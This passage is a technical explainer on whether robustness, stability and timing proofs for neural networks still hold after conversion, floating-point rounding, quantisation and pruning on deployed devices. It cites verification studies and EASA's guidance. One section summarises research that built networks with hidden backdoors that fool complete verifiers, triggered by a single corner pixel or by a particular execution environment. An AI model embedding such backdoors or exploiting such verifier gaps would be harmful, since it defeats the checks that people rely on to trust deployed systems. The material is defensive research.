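A transformer compares every part of its input with every other part, so the time for this step grows with the square of the input length. Doubling the input from 200 parts to 400 raises the number of comparisons in each attention head from 40,000 to 160,000. If the length is fixed, as it is for an image classifier, static analysis can treat the loops in this step like any others. If the length varies, the developer has to set a maximum and calculate the bound for that length.

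When a transformer generates text, the number of comparisons also grows with each token. Suppose the prompt has at most 1,000 tokens and the answer at most 500, and each new token is compared with itself and all earlier ones. The answer then requires at most 1,001 + 1,002 + ... + 1,500 = 625,250 comparisons in each head. Some timing tools can't handle an inner loop whose length depends on an outer one. Wilhelm and colleagues explain that Bound-T can often use the longest inner loop for every pass instead. In this example, the resulting bound is 500 × 1,500 = 750,000 comparisons, which is safe but 20 percent too high. Other tools avoid this excess by adding up the true lengths.

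## Whether a proof about the trained model holds for the deployed program

A static timing bound applies directly to what runs on the device, because the analysis starts from the program's machine code. Proofs of robustness and stability usually start from the trained model's equations and assume exact arithmetic. On the device, conversion may have altered the weights, the processor rounds its results, and an optimised program may add numbers in a different order.

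### A conversion error in the small network

Suppose a faulty conversion changes the output weight of h2 from -1 to -1.5, a much larger error than a working conversion tool would cause. The network now computes y = h1 - 1.5 × h2.

After conversion, y at (1, 0.5) falls from 1 to 1.5 - 0.75 = 0.75, so the alarm stays on. At (1.3, 0.2), h1 is 1.5 and h2 is 1.1, so y falls from 0.4 to 1.5 - 1.65 = -0.15 and the alarm goes off. This input is within 0.3 of (1, 0.5), so the earlier proof for ε = 0.3 does not hold for the converted network. The robust radius shrinks from 0.5 to 0.25.

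The other two properties change as well. The Lipschitz constant rises from 2 to 3, so noise of 0.3 can now change y by 0.9 instead of 0.6. The program also now needs an extra multiplication, which may increase its execution time.

A developer who compared the two networks' decisions only at (1, 0.5) would find nothing wrong. The conversion lowers y by 0.5 × h2, and h2 is 0.5 at that input but 1.1 at the worst-case input.

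The proof would still hold with a smaller error. If the weight became -(1 + e), y at (1.3, 0.2) would be 0.4 - 1.1 × e, which is above 0 for any e up to about 0.36. An 8-bit format with 255 evenly spaced values from -1 to 1 changes a weight by at most 0.004, and an error of that size here would change y by less than 0.005. But in a large network, errors in many thousands of weights can add up, and the smallest margin may be far below 0.4.

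### Rounding and the order of addition

Most processors store fractions as floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits. The common 32-bit format has 24 binary digits. Near 100 million, it can represent only every eighth whole number, so adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million. Computing 100,000,000 + 1 - 100,000,000 from left to right therefore gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1.

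Differences this large are rare in ordinary networks, but different programs add the same numbers in different orders. A program that uses vector instructions might split a sum of 3,072 products into eight partial sums and combine them at the end, so its result may differ from a simple loop's in the last few digits.

There is a standard limit on this error, which Murray (2026) uses in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. Apart from a minute term for numbers very close to zero, a sum of n products is wrong by at most

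((1 + u)^n - 1) × (sum of the products' absolute values)

in whatever order the program adds them. Here u is the largest relative error of a single operation, about 0.00000006 for 32-bit numbers and 0.0005 for 16-bit numbers. For 3,072 products, the factor in front is about 0.0002 in 32-bit arithmetic but 3.5 in 16-bit arithmetic. The 16-bit limit is larger than the sum itself, so it is useless, although the actual error is usually much smaller.

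### Proofs that failed under floating-point execution

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for counterexamples to robustness claims that a verifier had proved. They trained two small convolutional networks, one on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10. For each dataset, they took 32 test images on which MIPVerify, a complete verifier, had proved the network robust. They dimmed each image until MIPVerify could only just prove the claim, then searched for a nearby image that a program running the network would classify differently. They did this for five convolution implementations available in PyTorch, which gave 320 cases.

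There were counterexamples in 82 of the 320 cases, including at least one for each of the five programs. The program using the Winograd algorithm, which saves time by doing fewer multiplications but has larger rounding errors, failed most often, in 32 of its 64 cases. The other four programs together failed in 50 of 256. EASA lists Winograd algorithms among the optimisations that developers may use during implementation, as long as the model's behaviour doesn't change.

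These failure rates don't apply to ordinary images, because Jia and Rinard deliberately dimmed the images to use up the slack in each proof. CROWN's looser bounds gave some protection against false proofs. It proved robustness at 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but at none of the dimmed ones, so it produced no false proofs for the dimmed images. Jia and Rinard could still get a false proof from CROWN, but only by building a network for that purpose.

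Verifiers round numbers too. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built a tiny network with a single input, whose result is correct only if numbers of very different sizes are added in the right order. The verifier MIPVerify passes the network's constraints to a separate solver, and users can't easily control the order in which the solver adds. The researchers tried 8,500 versions of the network with three solvers. Every version had a counterexample, but MIPVerify reported each time that none existed.

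Zombori and colleagues also attached such a network to an ordinary digit classifier. The combined network passed verification just as the original did, yet an attacker could control its answers by changing one corner pixel. A very small change to the weights defeats this attack, but the researchers suspect that other attacks are possible.

Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden behaviour that appears only in certain execution environments, for example with a particular order of addition or numerical precision. Such a network may behave well in theory and on one device, but swap its two classes on another. A verifier can analyse the network's mathematical definition without error and still miss this.

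### A certifier with proved code

Verifiers can also be wrong because of ordinary programming errors. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* uses Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about the code, to rule out such errors in its certifier. The certifier's first stage runs once per network and computes upper bounds on the Lipschitz constants of the margins. The second stage compares each answer's margins with these bounds times ε, the maximum Euclidean length of the input change, and takes about 8 milliseconds.

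The researchers found three faults in an earlier certifier of the same design. One bug produced misleadingly low limits for networks with small weights. For one such network, the earlier certifier reported a certified accuracy of 98.42 percent at ε = 1.58, but the researchers found counterexamples for 8,682 of the test images it had certified. Another bug made it certify any answer in which all the scores were equal. The third fault was that rounding could reduce the computed limit to 0.

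The earlier certifier also estimated each layer's norm from below, so its limits could be too small even without a bug. The new one uses Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. Each round multiplies the matrix, initially the layer's weights, by its own transpose, which squares the norm. The square root of the sum of the final matrix's squared entries is never below that matrix's norm. The certifier takes this value and applies one further square root per round to undo the squaring, so the result is never below the layer's norm. For the first layer of the small network, whose Euclidean norm is √2, or about 1.414, the limit starts at 2 and falls to 1.682, 1.542 and 1.477 after one, two and three rounds.

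The certifier uses exact fractions to avoid rounding in its own calculations. This makes the first stage slow, and it took hours for a CIFAR-10 network with 3,072 inputs. The limits were still tight. On MNIST, it certified 95.74 percent of the test images at ε = 0.3, only 0.02 percentage points fewer than the earlier certifier. It handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms, and its proof assumes that the network itself runs in exact arithmetic.

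### How much the assumption matters in practice

Murray, who also worked on the Dafny certifier, tested that assumption and found 30 counterexamples to the certificates for each of three normally trained networks. Lipschitz limits usually overestimate how much a network's scores can change, but that margin did not always cover the rounding on the device. All the counterexamples were at values of ε between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, far too small to matter in practice. A search among ordinary 8-bit images found none at the ε that the networks were meant to withstand.

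Murray then altered the three networks so that large numbers cancelled out in exact arithmetic but left rounding errors on the device. The MNIST network's accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 percent, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3. Murray's search refuted 24 of those certificates. It also refuted 204 certificates (2.5 percent of those issued) on Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and 370 (7.9 percent) on CIFAR-10. The true numbers may be higher, because the search can miss counterexamples.

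A proof in exact arithmetic will probably hold on the device if the developer trained the network normally, runs it in 32-bit arithmetic and uses a realistic ε. A company that buys a network has less reason for confidence, because a certifier that assumes exact arithmetic can't distinguish a normal network from an altered one. The developer therefore needs a separate limit on the rounding error.

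### Proofs with a margin for error

Suppose the developer can show that the device's margin differs from the exact margin by at most E at every input in the perturbation set. If the exact margin stays above E throughout the set, the device's decision can't change. In the small network at (1, 0.5) with ε = 0.3, the exact margin is at least 0.4, so any E below 0.4 is small enough.

Jia and Rinard warn that verifying the network for ε = 0.1 and claiming robustness only for 0.09999 does not guarantee that the deployed program is robust, even at the smaller value. Rounding changes the output, and a smaller ε helps only if the margin grows as the perturbation set shrinks. If the margin is one billionth everywhere in the larger set, it is still one billionth in the smaller one.

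Murray's check starts from the margin that the device actually computes at the given input:

computed margin - L × ε - (error at the given input) - (largest error in the perturbation set) > 0

Here L is the Lipschitz constant of the exact margin. The first error term is needed because the computed margin may already be too high, and the second because rounding may lower the margin at the altered input.

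The same reasoning applies to the small network with ℓ∞ distances. If rounding changes y by at most 0.01 anywhere, the result at (1, 0.5) for ε = 0.3 is 1 - 0.6 - 0.01 - 0.01 = 0.38, and the proof succeeds. With the faulty weight of -1.5, the computed margin is 0.75. The error is 0.25 at that input and up to 0.55 elsewhere in the square, so the result is 0.75 - 0.6 - 0.25 - 0.55 = -0.65, and the proof correctly fails.

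The error limit has to cover every input in the perturbation set, so comparing outputs at test inputs isn't enough. Murray calculates the limit layer by layer. Each layer can multiply the incoming error by roughly the layer's norm, and also adds its own rounding error. The calculation also has to rule out overflow, which occurs when a result is too large for the number format.

The check lowers certified accuracy because it rejects some correct claims. Murray's worst-case limits can be loose, so another version of the check also runs the network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment and measures how far the 32-bit results deviate at each test input. HIGGS is a particle-physics task, and EMNIST is a collection of handwritten characters.

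| Network | Exact arithmetic assumed | 32-bit, worst-case limits | 32-bit, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |
| HIGGS | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

CIFAR-10 lost the most because rounding errors grow with the size of the inputs, and the Euclidean length of its inputs is about 207 times ε. Another EMNIST network has the same architecture as the CIFAR-10 one, but its inputs are only 35 times as long as ε, and it lost less than 1 percentage point.

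Murray's certifier rejected every false certificate found in the earlier experiments. It takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop, and its first stage took 19.5 seconds on CIFAR-10 instead of tens of hours, because it does most of its computation in 64-bit arithmetic and tracks the rounding. Accounting for the network's rounding eliminated no certificates in 64-bit arithmetic, but the certifier could not certify any inputs in 16-bit arithmetic.

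A proof assistant checked Murray's theory, but not the Python program that applies it. The theory also assumes that the device rounds each operation separately in the standard way. Chips and libraries that merge several operations into one can break this assumption. So can TensorFlow, a common machine learning library, which replaces very small 32-bit numbers with zero, so Murray ran the networks with a different program. Developers sometimes choose the same replacement to make execution times more predictable. Murray extends the theory to cover it, but the proof assistant has not checked that extension.

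### Verifying the quantised network

Quantisation limits a network's weights and intermediate results to evenly spaced values, which the device can store as whole numbers. Adding whole numbers gives the same result in any order, as long as nothing overflows. The developer can then describe the exact function the device computes and verify it.

Jia and Rinard explain how this could work even on floating-point hardware. If every weight and every intermediate result is a multiple of 1/16, every exact sum of products is a multiple of 1/256. Rounding the hardware's result to the nearest multiple of 1/256 then recovers the exact sum, as long as the hardware's total error is less than half of 1/256.

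Quantisation still changes the trained model, and it can preserve one property while breaking another. Suppose the small network rounds h1 and h2 to the nearest 0.25, which is unusually coarse. Each is then off by at most 0.125, so y is off by at most 0.25. The exact margin around (1, 0.5) is at least 1 - 2ε, so the alarm stays on for any ε below 0.375, and the proof for ε = 0.3 still holds.

The proof of stability does not hold for the quantised network. If x1 is 1.125 and x2 rises from 0.499 to 0.501, the rounded h1 jumps from 1.5 to 1.75 and the rounded h2 drops from 0.75 to 0.5. So y jumps from 0.75 to 1.25, although the original y rises by only 0.004. The original network was stable for noise of 0.1 and a tolerance of 0.2, but the quantised one is not. It also has no Lipschitz constant, because its output can jump by 0.5 however small the input change is. If the rounding steps were 0.01,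 noise of 0.1 could change y by at most 0.22, so a developer could keep the stability claim by raising the tolerance to 0.22.

The jumps also make verification harder, because the methods for ReLU networks rely on functions made of connected straight pieces. Some tools instead translate the network into C code and verify the code, including its rounding. Murray reports that these tools remain limited to small networks. One benchmark for them goes up to 170,000 parameters, and the tools solve few of its problems. Jia and Rinard point out that sound and complete verifiers exist for binarised networks, which are an extreme case of quantised networks, but wrote in 2020 that researchers had studied quantised networks much less than ordinary ones.

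A developer could also verify the original network and separately bound the difference between its outputs and those of the quantised version. Tools exist for this comparison, but according to Murray they assume both networks run in exact arithmetic. The developer would still need to bound the error in any part that uses floating-point numbers.

### How work on one property can undo another

Most ways of making a network faster alter the function it computes. Fixed-point arithmetic, which made the racing-car controller's timing predictable, rounds differently from the arithmetic used in training. Vector instructions and multiple cores can change the order in which numbers are added.

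Pruning, which removes weights that seem unimportant, can change the function much more. If a developer removed h2 from the small network, y would be max(0, x1 + x2). At (1, -0.5), y would then be 0.5, so the alarm would sound when it should be silent, even though the robust radius at (1, 0.5) would rise from 0.5 to 0.75. Jia and Rinard also mention that the verifier MIPVerify sometimes returned "not a number" for pruned networks instead of a usable result.

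Some ways of making a network more robust or more stable also slow it down. The drone's avoidance network takes at most 70 ms and has to finish within 78 ms to allow for waiting and interruptions. If the runs happened one after another, randomized smoothing with 100 noisy copies of the input would take up to 7 seconds, and averaging five networks to reduce differences between retrainings would take up to 350 ms. A processor that does the runs in parallel could shorten these times, but the developer would need a new timing bound for it.

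Limiting the norms of the layers during training avoids this conflict. It improves stability, makes robustness easier to prove, and reduces how much each layer can amplify rounding errors, without adding computation on the device. But too strict a limit can make the model less accurate.

### An order of verification

When a program misses its deadline, the developer usually has to change the arithmetic, the code or the network's structure, and each of these can invalidate the proofs of robustness and stability. When a robustness proof fails, the developer usually retrains the network, which changes the weights but often leaves the timing bound intact. It therefore makes sense to settle the timing first:

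1. Before the final training, choose the platform, the number format and the network's structure, and check that a program with provisional weights meets the deadline.
2. Train the network with that number format in mind, and use fast verifiers to find obvious failures of robustness and stability.
3. Convert and optimise the network, then fix the compiler settings and the order of the calculations.
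4. Calculate the final timing bound from the machine code.
5. Prove robustness and stability for the quantised function, or prove them for the trained model with a margin that covers the device's errors.
6. Compare the device's outputs with the predicted ones. A difference larger than the error limit would refute the limit.

If the developer later adds smoothing or more networks to improve robustness, the timing bound has to be calculated again.

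EASA doesn't require developers to work through its objectives in sequence, and describes learning processes as "highly iterative". A developer who did work strictly in sequence could finish the robustness proofs before discovering that the program is too slow. EASA also wants developers to return to the learning process for any optimisation that affects the model's behaviour, and to verify the changed model there.

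Under Objective IMP-06, the developer lists the properties of the trained model that the deployed model must retain, then verifies that conversion, optimisation and development have not "adversely altered" them. EASA expects this to require specific methods, such as formal methods. Elsewhere in the guidance, it suggests that developers could run the same test data through both models and check that the results match. This would be weak evidence that robustness and stability had been retained. The network with the faulty weight of -1.5, for example, makes the right decision at (1, 0.5) and fails only at other inputs in the perturbation set.

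IMP-06 takes into account the output differences that the developer has allowed under IMP-01. The developer can derive this allowance from the proofs. For the small network's alarm around (1, 0.5), the allowance is the earlier limit of 0.4, but stability can require a much smaller one. Suppose noise of 0.1 may change y by no more than 0.25. In the exact network, this noise can already change y by 0.2, which leaves 0.05 for device errors. The device can be wrong at both of the inputs being compared, so each error can be at most 0.025. The developer would have to prove that limit for the whole ODD.

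A company that buys a finished library also has to meet IMP-06, although it may never see the trained model the supplier built it from. It would need the supplier's evidence that the inference model kept the properties, or would have to verify them directly on that model.
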